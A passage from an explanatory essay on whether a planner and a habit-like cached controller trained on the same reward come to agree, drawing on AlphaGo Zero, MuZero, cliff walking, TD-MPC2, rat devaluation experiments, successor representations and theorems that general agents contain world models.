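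After 40 days of training together, the network and the search still disagreed enough to matter. But their ratings don't show how often they chose different moves, because a player can lose a game of Go through one bad move among a hundred good ones.

The training method should reduce this disagreement. During self-play, the search starts from the network's move preferences and often revises them. Silver and colleagues trained the network to match the search's choices and to predict the winner of the game. Suppose the network gives the best move a probability of 20% and the search raises this to 60%. After training on many such positions, the network might start at 60%, and a new search could raise that to 90%. If the search could no longer improve on the network in any position, the network would have nothing left to copy. Until then, each improvement in the network gives the search a better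 starting point, so both can get stronger without the gap closing.

The network must also be able to represent what the search finds. Suppose the agent with two rooms trained a network that couldn't tell them apart. The search would choose to continue in the first room and stop in the second. Three out of four training examples would be "continue", so the network would learn to continue with a probability of 75% in both. More searches wouldn't change this. A larger network might distinguish the rooms, but no network could store the result of a deep search from every position in Go.

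MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, doesn't need the rules of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero learns an abstract model of the game and searches with that, using the same loop in which search improves the training targets and training improves later search. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) examined what search contributes by removing or changing parts of MuZero in several environments. Search helped most during training, by providing better targets and more informative experience. Simple, shallow searches often worked as well as more complex ones.

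In most of these tasks, a network trained with search did nearly as well when the search was switched off after training. Search after training helped strongly only in nine-by-nine Go and in Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing up a jointed arm. In unfamiliar situations, search helped only slightly, and only if the model was very accurate.

This is the best evidence here that training on search results can remove most of the practical harm of a conflict. However, the study suggests that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning. The same doubt applies to MR.Q's success without planning, which also comes from comparing different agents rather than comparing one network with its own search. A network and a search can also score similarly while making different choices, because they may disagree often about actions that are almost equally good, or rarely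 about one that decides the game.

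## Can one reward teach two controllers different things?

So far, lasting disagreements have come from too little experience, a changing world or a shortage of memory. Two controllers trained on the same reward can still disagree when experience is endless, the world never changes, and every action in every state has its own entry in memory. They can use the reward to compute different quantities, and endless experience can still leave out some actions.

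### Different discount factors

An agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait five steps for a reward of 3. The later reward is worth 3 × γ^5 now, where γ is the discount factor. That is 1.77 for a planner with γ = 0.9, which chooses to wait, and 0.50 for a cache with γ = 0.7, which chooses the immediate reward. Each value is correct for its own discount factor, so more training won't remove the conflict.

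The options tie when γ^5 = 1/3, or γ ≈ 0.803. Two controllers conflict here whenever their discount factors fall on either side of that value. Even a tiny difference between discount factors makes controllers conflict on some choices. With factors of 0.90 and 0.89, both wait for the 3. But if the later reward were 1.75, it would be worth 1.03 at a factor of 0.90 and 0.98 at 0.89, so only the first controller would pass up the immediate reward of 1.

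An agent that combines two such controllers can reverse its own plans. Suppose it weights the planner's values at 30% and the cache's at 70%. When the small reward of 1 is available at once, waiting for the large one is worth 0.3 × 1.77 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.88, so the agent takes the small reward. Five steps earlier, the small reward is worth 0.29 and the large one 0.37, so the agent prefers to wait. Neither controller would reverse its ranking alone.

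A programmer might give the cache a lower discount factor so that it learns faster. In the worst case, the number of tries that Q-learning needs grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts that number by a factor of about 81 for the same accuracy. But the cache would then approach different values from the planner's.

### A walk along a cliff

Two controllers can also share a discount factor and evaluate different policies. The standard illustration is cliff walking, a task from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent walks across a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. Every move has a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting.

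The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves: one up, eleven across and one down. The route along the top row takes 17. An agent that never made a mistake would therefore score −13 on the first route and −17 on the second.

The task separates Q-learning from SARSA, an on-policy method named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The two methods differ only in their targets:

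Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

In *sarsa vs q learning*, a tutorial on the task, the agent explores by departing from its highest-valued action 10% of the time. If it then picks one of the four directions at random, it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off the cliff from each of the ten cells along the edge. Its chance of falling at least once along the whole edge is about 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. The penalty for a fall is 100, while the edge route saves only four moves. SARSA includes the falls in its values and settles on a route further from the cliff. Q-learning calculates its values as if the agent will always take the best action afterwards, so it settles on the edge. Zhong found the same pattern in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and describes SARSA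 as the conservative method, which takes longer to reach the goal.

A planner that computes the best policy would also choose the edge, and would conflict with a SARSA cache for as long as the agent kept exploring at this rate. The planner's values are correct for an agent that never strays, but SARSA's correctly account for this agent's exploratory steps. While it keeps exploring this much, the agent earns more by following SARSA.

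The conflict disappears if the agent gradually stops exploring. Let ε be the probability of a random move. Walking along the edge leads to about 10 × ε/4 = 2.5ε falls per crossing, which reduce the total reward by 250ε. A route one row higher avoids almost all of this risk but takes two more moves, so the edge is better once 250ε is less than 2, or ε is below about 0.8%. Lecture slides from Tulane University give the schedule ε = 1/k for a related method, where k is the episode number. On that schedule, ε would fall below 0.8% after about 125 episodes, and SARSA's values would adjust some time later. The agent would still make an unlimited number of random moves, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

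The reason the agent strays also matters. If the ground were slippery and one move in ten went in a random direction whatever the agent chose, the slips would be part of the transition probabilities, so Q-learning and the planner would account for them and avoid the edge too.

### When the planner chooses the data

Recent work on robot control has found a related mismatch in TD-MPC2, a program that Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2023. TD-MPC2 learns a model and two networks, one that estimates action values and a policy network that proposes actions. Before each move, a planner tries hundreds of short action sequences in the model. It scores each by the predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state, and the robot takes the first action of the best sequence.

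All these parts learn from the same reward and the same stored experience. But the value network estimates the reward the robot would receive if the policy network chose its actions, while the planner chooses the actions that produce the data. The policy network may favour actions that the planner almost never takes. The value network then has to estimate their value from other examples, and new data rarely correct those estimates.

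Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured the resulting errors by comparing the estimated value with the average reward over 100 runs of the policy network. The error was 15% on a simple task with four numbers per action, 231% for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid robot tasks with 61 numbers per action. In the humanoid tasks, the estimates were far too high and did not tend to converge to the true values.

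A small example illustrates the problem. It has two end states, one of which has too high a stored value. The agent knows all the rewards and plans one step ahead. When it starts on the left, it always finds the best route and earns 10, so it never visits the overrated state or corrects the error. When it starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that only followed its stored values would have gone to the overrated state early and discovered the mistake.

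Lin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the gap between the planner's performance and the policy network's can grow from one round of training to the next. They conclude that we should always expect a fairly large gap, but an upper limit can't show that. With their settings (γ = 0.99 and plans of three steps), the limit can grow more than sixtyfold in each round, so it rules out very little, and the measurements are better evidence.

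Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, found the gap directly in performance. On the simplest of three running tasks, the policy network did about as well as the planner. On the two harder ones, with a humanoid and a dog, it did much worse. The estimated improvement from planning on these two tasks kept increasing during training, so more experience made the two controllers disagree more.

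The values can also be too low. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner had to evaluate the actions of a much stronger policy. It gave almost the same low value to every run, apparently because its training data had no actions that good. A version trained with the planner made much smaller errors. So the data the planner collects can correct some values while leaving others wrong.

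The usual remedy is to bring the policy network closer to the planner. Lin and colleagues do this by training the policy to maximise

Q(s, a) − α × log π(a | s) + β × log μ(a | s)

averaged over the actions that it proposes. Here π is the policy network's probability for an action and μ is the planner's. The second term encourages varied actions, with α now setting its weight, and the third penalises actions that the planner was unlikely to take. The change needs fewer than ten lines of code. In Wang and colleagues' method, BMPC, the policy network imitates the planner outright. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) treats TD-MPC2 and BMPC as two settings of a single method, and notes that Lin and colleagues gave up some theoretical guarantees for the sake of simplicity.

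In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) compared these methods with their own, PL-MPC. The table gives average scores on five tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of tests with a simulated humanoid, together with the benchmark's reference scores.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² | PL-MPC | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 891 | 651 | 922 | 911 | 700 |
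| Run | 196 | 358 | 852 | 658 | 700 |
| Slide | 210 | 498 | 902 | 910 | 700 |
| Hurdle | 86 | 165 | 199 | 466 | 700 |
| Balance, hard version | 102 | 104 | 98 | 387 | 800 |

The scores for TD-MPC2 come from 2 million steps of training and the others from 3 million, so longer training may explain part of the difference. But Lin and colleagues compared their method with TD-MPC2 after 2 million steps each, and their method's average score on HumanoidBench was more than double TD-MPC2's.

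Alignment made almost no difference on the harder balancing task. Boyalakuntla and colleagues argue that it fixes only one part of the loop between planning and learning. Their method also trains the value network on rewards from several steps at once, penalises plans that end in states with uncertain values, and gives more weight to imitating successful runs. The full method raised the average on the balancing task from 98 to 387, though results varied widely between training runs, and the average on the running task fell.

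We can't isolate the effect of evaluating a different policy in these agents, because they also rely on neural networks and finite data. If an agent had a full table and tried every action endlessly, its value estimates would be correct for the policy network, whichever controller collected the data. But the choice of actions can matter even with a full table, because it determines which errors the agent can correct.

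### Actions the agent no longer tries

Suppose a rat at a junction can enter a tunnel or eat a crumb worth 0.4. The tunnel leads to a room with a feeder that gives food worth 1 on four tries out of five. On the rat's first visit, the feeder jams, so the cached value of the tunnel stays at 0. The rat then eats the crumb, and the cached value of doing so rises to 0.2. From then on, the rat always takes the action with the higher cached value, which is eating the crumb.

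Some trials start in a corridor whose only exit leads to the same room. On these trials the rat uses the feeder repeatedly, and both controllers learn that it is worth 0.8 on average. The planner's model also includes where the tunnel leads, so the planner now values the tunnel at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and recommends it. But Q-learning updates the tunnel's cached value only when the rat enters it. The rat keeps eating the crumb instead, so the cached value stays at 0 and the controllers never agree.

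The conflict would end quickly if the planner took control at the junction. With α = 0.5, two trips through the tunnel would raise its cached value to 0.36 and then 0.54, above the crumb's. Occasional random choices or replay of the tunnel would also end it. The conflict is permanent only if the cache controls the choice and the agent neither explores nor replays.

An agent may have good reasons to stop exploring. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that exploration gives up reward now and may lead into traps from which the agent can't recover. He also proves a theorem about what an agent can learn without it. Suppose the agent follows a policy π, and its model's predictions of what will happen under π come to match the truth closely enough. Then, with probability 1,

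V_model(π) − V_true(π) → 0

where V is the expected discounted reward from following π. The theorem applies even when what happens next depends on the agent's whole history. However, it guarantees correct values only for the policy that the agent follows. Another policy could be much better, and if the agent wrongly estimates it to be worse, it may never find out.

Because the theorem is about agents that learn a model, the same limitation applies to planners. Suppose there is also a door at the junction that the rat has never opened. The planner might start by assuming that the door is equally likely to lead to a room worth 1 or an empty one, and value it at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The cache might start at 0. With the crumb worth 0.4, the planner would recommend the door and the cache would recommend the crumb. If the cache controls the choice, the rat will never learn which estimate of the door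 was closer. Leike contrasts ordinary agents with ones that seek only information, which can learn the values of actions they don't take because they never have to give up exploration to earn reward.

The convergence proof requires endless tries of every action in every state, not just endless experience, so both conflicts could be called cases of limited data. That description fits the door, because nobody has observed what lies behind it. It fits the tunnel less well, because the rat has already learned where the tunnel leads and what the feeder is worth, and the planner has combined these facts. The agent as a whole has all the important information, but the cache can't use it without another trip or a replay.

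In either case, more time won't help if the rat keeps behaving the same way. So neither conflict is transient if the rat's policy counts as one of the conditions of learning. Calling the data limited identifies the missing premise but doesn't show that the agent will ever satisfy it.

### Habits that store no value

The cache in these examples stores an estimate of reward, but some researchers think that habits store no such estimate. In 2019, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed that a habit reflects how often an animal has taken an action in a situation, regardless of how well it turned out. Edward Thorndike proposed a similar idea more than a century ago, as *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* recounts. According to his law of exercise, people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it led to reward. This law is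 less famous than his law of effect, according to which actions that lead to reward become more likely.

A simple version of such a habit gives each action a strength, H, between 0 and 1. Whenever the agent acts, the strengths change as follows:

action taken: H_new = H_old + α × (1 − H_old)

other actions: H_new = (1 − α) × H_old

Reward doesn't appear in either equation. If the agent keeps choosing an action with the same frequency, its strength will hover around that frequency.

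Suppose a rat has eaten the crumb 50 times before it presses the lever by accident and finds the pellet. With α = 0.1, the habit strength is then about 0.90 for the crumb and 0.10 for the lever. The planner values the lever at 0.9 and the crumb at 0.4, so the two controllers conflict. If the planner takes over, six more presses make the lever the stronger habit. If the rat instead chooses by a weighted average of the two, with 40% of the weight on habit, the crumb scores 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60 and the lever 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. The rat goes back to the crumb, which strengthens that habit further, and it never switches to the lever, even though the planner's values are correct and the cage stays the same.

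*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* provides some experimental support for this kind of habit. The study varied how often participants made a response independently of the response's value. Responses that participants had made more often during training became stronger habits, and this form of habit had little relation to measures based on value. But the mechanism is difficult to infer from everyday routines, because people may drink coffee every morning out of repetition or because they enjoy it every time.

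The older view, that habits are cached values, still has supporters. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial, points out that both theories explain why a well-trained animal keeps working for food it no longer wants. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* describes an experiment designed to separate habits from deliberate choices. Participants learned a sequence of actions that usually earned a reward, but on some similar-looking trials a different response was better, so habit and goal conflicted. The researchers modelled the choices with a controller that learns from reward and a separate tendency to repeat actions regardless of reward.

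### What counts as the same training signal?

A defender of convergence can reply that most of these controllers don't share a training signal in the relevant sense, because their objectives differ in discount factor or target policy even though the reward is the same. Lin and colleagues, for example, include the discount factor, γ, in their definition of the control problem. On this view, controllers with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.7 are solving different problems, so their different answers are unsurprising.

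*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) gives some support to this reply. It discusses policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and don't need stored values to act. Fox and Loewenstein point out that these methods, which some researchers had called value-free, still need an estimate of an action's value to decide how to change its probability. In general, policy-gradient methods reach the same optimal policy as methods that store values, because both maximise the same expected discounted reward. So two controllers can work very differently inside and still agree if they share an objective.

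The same paper shows that a small change to a learning method can change its objective. If a policy-gradient method learned from the immediate reward instead of the total reward that follows, it would in general learn a worse policy. In the lever task, given the same pellets and crumbs, it would always favour the crumb, because pressing the lever brings no immediate reward.

The reply works for different discount factors and for SARSA on the cliff, since the proof explicitly requires the same discount factor and target policy. But it also makes the claim much narrower, because we could no longer predict that two controllers will agree from the fact that they receive the same reward. We would also have to know how each one uses the reward, which an observer who sees only the pellets can't tell.

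The reply doesn't work for the tunnel, where the planner and the cache have the same reward, discount factor and target policy but disagree forever. The rat's choices prevent one of them from correcting its estimate. A shared objective determines which values are correct, but each controller also needs the right experience to learn them.

Habits formed by repetition alone are harder to classify. They have no objective that refers to reward, so the defender can reasonably exclude them, but reward still shapes them indirectly. If a rat's planner learns to press a lever for food and the rat presses it every day, the resulting habit exists only because of the food. If animal habits work this way, a proof about controllers with a shared objective may be sound and still not apply to the conflict between habit and planning in animals.

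## If their values agree, is the conflict over?

Suppose every premise of the proof holds, and the rat has practised until both controllers value pressing the lever at 0.9. We then make the rat ill after it eats its usual pellets, so the food becomes worth nothing to it. In the planner's model, the press leads to a pellet and the pellet to food, so the planner's value for the press becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0. The cache stores only the number 0.9, with no record of where it came from, so its value stays at 0.9. If the magazine also holds a crumb worth 0.4, the planner now selects the crumb, while the cache still selects the lever.

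Before the illness, the controllers agreed but had a latent conflict, meaning they would disagree after some change in the world or in what counts as a reward. More practice with good pellets would not have removed this conflict, because the cached value was already correct and practice would not have changed it.

Practice after the change does remove the conflict. If the rat keeps pressing the lever and eating the worthless pellets, and the learning rate α is 0.5, the cached value of pressing stays at 0.9 on the first trial because the value of entering the magazine has not yet fallen. It then drops to 0.675, 0.45 and 0.28 over the next three trials. The rat therefore makes four useless presses before the cached value of pressing falls below that of the crumb.

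### What rats do when food loses its appeal

Psychologists look for this kind of conflict with a test called reward devaluation. Once hungry rats have learned to press a lever for food pellets, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. They then return the rats to the lever and count the presses, but deliver no food. If pellets still dropped, the rats could learn by tasting them that pressing no longer earned something they wanted, and even a pure cache would eventually stop. Because the missing food may discourage any rat, the experimenters compare the count with that of rats whose food kept its value, or with the count for a second action that earned a different food.

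Daw and colleagues collected results from several such experiments:

| Action | Training | After devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Lever press, one food | moderate | rats press less |
| Lever press, one food | extensive | rats press about as much as before |
| Lever press and chain pull, a different food for each | extensive | rats work less for the devalued food |
| Magazine entry | moderate or extensive | rats enter less |

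The evidence on magazine entry is the weakest, because the effect was significant only after the researchers pooled the normal rats with two groups that had brain lesions. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also cites a failure to replicate the effect of extensive training in animals. The test works only if the food has lost its appeal. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Researchers have struggled to induce such habits in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts, and Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, still call the shift from goal-directed action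 to habit challenging to replicate.

### How practice hands control to the cache

The rats with the most practice should have the most accurate values, yet they adapt worst when the food goes bad. Daw and colleagues explain this with their rule that the controller with the more certain value estimates determines the action.

In their simulation, each controller keeps a probability distribution over the values an action might have. The mean is its estimate and the variance is its uncertainty. The planner is uncertain because several models of the task fit its experience, and they give the press different values. Each step of its search also adds noise, which increases its variance. The cache avoids this noise but needs more trials, because its distribution for the press narrows only after its distribution for the next state has narrowed. Both variances stay above zero because the task might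 change.

Some invented numbers show how control can pass from one to the other. After n trials, let the variances be

planner: 0.001 + 0.003 × (steps of search) + 0.1/n

cache: 0.005 + 0.4/n

Valuing the lever takes two steps of search. After 20 trials the planner's variance is 0.012 and the cache's is 0.025, so the planner controls the choice. The variances are equal after 150 trials, and after that the cache's is lower. Valuing a magazine entry takes only one step, and the planner's variance for it always stays lower.

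Suppose that spreading the rat's experience over two actions and two foods doubles the variance that comes from possible changes in the task, from 0.001 to 0.002 for the planner and from 0.005 to 0.010 for the cache. The planner then keeps the lever as well:

| Action, after very long training | Planner's variance | Cache's variance | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press, one food | 0.007 | 0.005 | cache |
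| Magazine entry, one food | 0.004 | 0.005 | planner |
| Lever press, two foods | 0.008 | 0.010 | planner |

The actual simulation, averaged over 250 runs for one food and 1,000 for two, gave the same pattern. When Daw and colleagues devalued the food at various points in training, the planner's value for pressing fell immediately and the cache's didn't change. The simulated rat therefore pressed less only when the planner controlled its behavior.

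So practice brings the controllers' values together, but for some actions it also gives control to the controller that responds worse to change. Early in training the values differ a good deal, but the planner is in control, so a devaluation does little harm. Later the values barely differ, but the same devaluation would leave the rat working for food it doesn't want.

The model also offers a new explanation for why rats sometimes have to taste the devalued food before they stop working for it. The usual explanation is that the planner needs the taste to learn what the food is now worth. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting makes the planner more certain, which helps it regain control from the cache. If they are right, rats with a disabled cache should stop without tasting the food first.

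### When is it worth planning?

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a different rule for choosing between the controllers. In their model, planning gives exact values but takes time that the animal could spend earning food. The animal plans only if

expected benefit of planning > average reward per second × seconds of planning

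The benefit of planning is how much the animal's choice would improve, on average, if it knew an action's true value. Suppose that early in training the cached value of the lever is 0.45, with true values of 0 and 0.9 equally likely, and the cached value of the crumb is 0.4. If the lever's true value is 0, planning would make the rat switch to the crumb and gain 0.4. If it is 0.9, planning would change nothing. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so a rat that earns 0.1 per second should be willing to plan for up to two seconds. After long practice, the cached estimate for the lever might have narrowed to between 0.8 and 1. No value in that range would change the choice, so the benefit is 0 and the rat stops planning.

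The weakness of this rule is that the animal must estimate the benefit of planning from the cache alone, since consulting the planner would use up the time it is trying to save. If the cache has not experienced a devaluation, the estimated benefit stays at 0 just when planning would help most. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with verbal instructions to people, which can improve the planner's knowledge without affecting the cache.

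Their simulation compared 40 training trials with 240. After 40, the simulated rat stopped preferring the lever as soon as the food became aversive. After 240, its choices didn't change at first, because it had stopped planning after roughly the hundredth trial. It began to plan again only later in the test, as unrewarded presses lowered the average reward and brought the cached values closer together.

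The two models make different predictions about a rat that works for two foods. In Daw and colleagues' model, control depends only on uncertainty, so the planner can stay in control even if one food is much better. In Keramati and colleagues' model, the planner stays in control because the foods are close in value. If one were clearly better, their model predicts that long practice should make this choice habitual too.

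### Degrees of flexibility

An agent doesn't have to be fully flexible or fully rigid. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ (expected discounted visits to s′) × (reward in s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. The visits and the rewards are in separate lists, so the agent can replace a reward without relearning the visits.

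Suppose a rat at a junction can go through a left or a right door. The left door leads through room A to a cell with food worth 1, and the right door leads through room B to a cell with a crumb worth 0.4. With γ = 0.9, each door gives 0.81 expected visits to its own cell, so the left door is worth 0.81 and the right door 0.324. After enough practice, a planner, a cache and a successor representation would all agree on these values.

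Now we swap the food and the crumb, then start the rat in rooms A and B so that it discovers the swap. The planner switches to the right door. The successor representation does too, because it now values the left door at 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324 and the right door at 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The cache still favours the left door, because the rat has not gone through either door since the swap.

If we leave the food where it was and swap the passages instead, room A leads to the crumb and room B to the food. The rat again learns this by starting in the rooms. The planner switches doors, but the successor representation doesn't. Its expected visits from room A are now correct, but those from the left door are still to the cell with the food, because it has cached the route just as the ordinary cache has stored the reward.

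Even a successor representation that recalculates its expected visits from an up-to-date map fails after a third kind of change. Suppose room B has a second exit to a cell that was always empty, so the rat never went there. We put food worth 2 in that cell and start the rat there so that it finds the food. Going right is now worth 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. But the expected visits are still calculated from the rat's old behavior, so they include none to this cell, and the estimated value of the right door stays the same.

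In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated these three kinds of change in grid mazes. The table lists which changes each method can handle before the agent travels the whole route again.

| Method | Changed rewards | Changed connections | New reward in a place the agent used to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
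| Ordinary cache | no | no | no |
| Successor representation, learned from experience | yes | no | no |
| Successor representation, recalculated from a map | yes | yes | no |
| Ordinary cache with enough replay | yes | yes | yes |
| Successor representation with enough replay | yes | yes | yes |
| Full planner | yes | yes | yes |

Replay needs time, and in the third task the researchers gave the successor representation 10,000 replayed steps. With too few steps, it could still handle changed rewards, while the ordinary cache failed all three tests. Russek and colleagues stress that no choice of step size or other setting lets a method pass a test that it fails in the table.

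A latent conflict is possible wherever two rows of the table differ. The ordinary devaluation test changes only rewards, so it can't expose a conflict between a planner and a successor representation. Both would stop pressing for the spoiled food, and they would differ only when someone blocked a passage.

People seem to have some of this partial flexibility. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a human version of the task with the two doors. Participants first learn two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the later parts again, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and choose between the two starting points. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences.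 A pure planner would adapt equally well to both changes, and a pure cache would adapt to neither. But a successor representation learned only from experience can't fully explain flexible behavior, since there is some early evidence that animals can find their way around a new obstacle.

### Must a capable agent have a model?

Each agent in these examples learned a single task. An agent that can pursue many goals in the same world might have less room for latent conflict, because it would have to know what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this idea.

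The agent picks an action based on a goal and the history so far. The simplest goals are to reach some state, or take some action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of up to n of these in a fixed order, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of up to n parts, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

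If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, then an outsider who knows nothing but the agent's policy can calculate an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the faulty lever, which gives a pellet on four presses out of five, P is 0.8. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for goals of up to 11 parts, 0.06 for 101 parts and 0.02 for 1,001. Even with δ = 0.9, the error for 1,001 parts is at most 0.06. So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it meets the bound on long enough goals.

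The outsider gets the estimate by offering the agent choices. Suppose the agent can press the faulty lever ten times, and its first action must be a bet on getting either at most k pellets or more than k. The chance of getting at most seven is 32%, and the chance of getting at most eight is 62%. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than seven" when k is 7 and on "at most eight" when k is 8. From this switch, the outsider can infer that the lever works about eight times in ten.

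The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the full state and never choose at random. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent learned or how it works inside.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if all the goals concern only what happens immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent's policy gives no useful bound on any transition probability. For instance, if an agent picks the better of two levers for an immediate pellet, we can't tell from its choice how often either lever works. For longer-term goals, they conclude that a general agent can't be trained without learning a model of the world.

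They also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so they didn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. With δ = 1/2, an agent could choose its side of every bet by coin toss and reveal nothing. The guarantee is somewhat weaker. For the faulty lever, with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 201 parts, the bound on the error rises from 0.042 to 0.066.

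Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Each goal offers only two alternatives, such as one jam or a run of pellets. For the faulty lever, the chance of a jam is 0.2, the chance of seven pellets in a row is 0.21, and the chance of eight is 0.17. A perfect agent would therefore bet on seven pellets over one jam, but on one jam over eight pellets. From these two bets alone, we can infer that the chance of a jam is between about 0.188 and 0.203. With goals of this kind, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

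The result also extends to agents that can't see the full state, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because the proof uses goals for which choosing the first action correctly and then moving at random is optimal. The goals also refer to hidden states, so an agent could achieve one without knowing it. Cifuentes points out that the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all if the goals referred only to what it can observe, and that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick.

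### Having a model without using it

These theorems are the best reason to expect that capable agents will converge on more than a table of values. They don't show that such an agent will respond well to a change, because an agent can contain a model in this sense without planning with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish how an agent uses its model.

A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so an outsider could work out from it that the lever gives a pellet on four presses out of five. Suppose the lever then starts giving a pellet on only one press in five. A planner can correct one number, from 0.8 to 0.2, and every plan that involves the lever changes with it. In the table, the old probability is spread over a huge number of entries, and correcting a few leaves the rest unchanged.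 The outsider would still recover 0.8 from the uncorrected entries, so the model in the table is as out of date as any cached value.

The theorem assumes an agent that handles new goals well, as long as they are among those it is competent at and it knows which goal it now has. It follows that the agent has a model, but we can't infer the reverse, that an agent with a model will be flexible. An ordinary cache trained on one reward doesn't meet the assumption, since it has no input for a goal.

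The theorem also applies to the agent as a whole. If a planner makes an agent competent at many goals, the recovered model may describe information that the planner has and a cache in the same agent lacks. The competence bound does limit the damage: if the agent has δ = 0.1 even when the cache sometimes takes control, conflict can reduce its chance of success at any of these goals by at most a tenth of the best possible chance. But that limit holds only while the environment stays the same, and the agent may have little information about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 parts, the theorem allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability.

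Coping with a new environment takes more knowledge than coping with a new goal. Suppose each successful press lights a lamp and drops a pellet at once. A model that predicts both is enough to plan for any goal in this cage. But the agent can't use it to predict whether the pellet would still drop if someone unscrewed the lamp, because the same probabilities fit a cage where the lamp triggers the pellet and one where it doesn't. Richens and colleagues draw this distinction by combining their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Tom Everitt. That work showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of causes.

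Rats trained extensively on one lever normally keep pressing it even after the food has lost its appeal. But Daw and colleagues cite experiments in which disabling the infralimbic cortex, a small part of the prefrontal cortex, made such rats press less for food they no longer wanted. Disabling part of the brain is unlikely to have taught them what the lever produced, so they had probably kept that knowledge throughout training without using it while habit controlled their pressing.

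## Does a temporary conflict matter for how an advanced agent behaves?

In the example with the spoiled pellets, the rat made four useless presses before its habit changed to reflect what it already knew. If both controllers pursue the same rational ends, as Daw and colleagues hold, at least one is mistaken when they recommend different actions. The conflict is then an error of estimation, which further learning should remove.

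The same theory suggests that conflict should shrink as agents become more capable. In the theory, the brain needs two controllers only because the ideal calculation, which would make full use of its experience, is intractable. An agent that could do this calculation would need no cache, so its planner would have nothing to conflict with. No real agent can do it, but more computing power allows deeper search, and more experience reduces the errors of both controllers. Halving the error takes about four times as much experience, so an agent with a hundred times as much would have about a tenth of the error.

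An agent with nearly correct values should also lose little when a remaining conflict leads it to follow the wrong controller. Outward signs of indecision fade with practice too. Dolan and Dayan describe how rats at a junction in a maze hesitate and look back and forth, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Rats do this less as they learn, and researchers took the decline as evidence of a shift from mental search to more automatic control.

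### Mistakes before learning ends

Agents act long before they finish learning. Suppose an agent's controllers conflict in 1% of decisions, and conflicts are independent from one decision to the next. A task of 1,000 decisions then contains ten conflicts on average, and the chance of having none is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. For a 99% chance of no conflict during the task, the controllers could conflict in only about 1 in 100,000 decisions.

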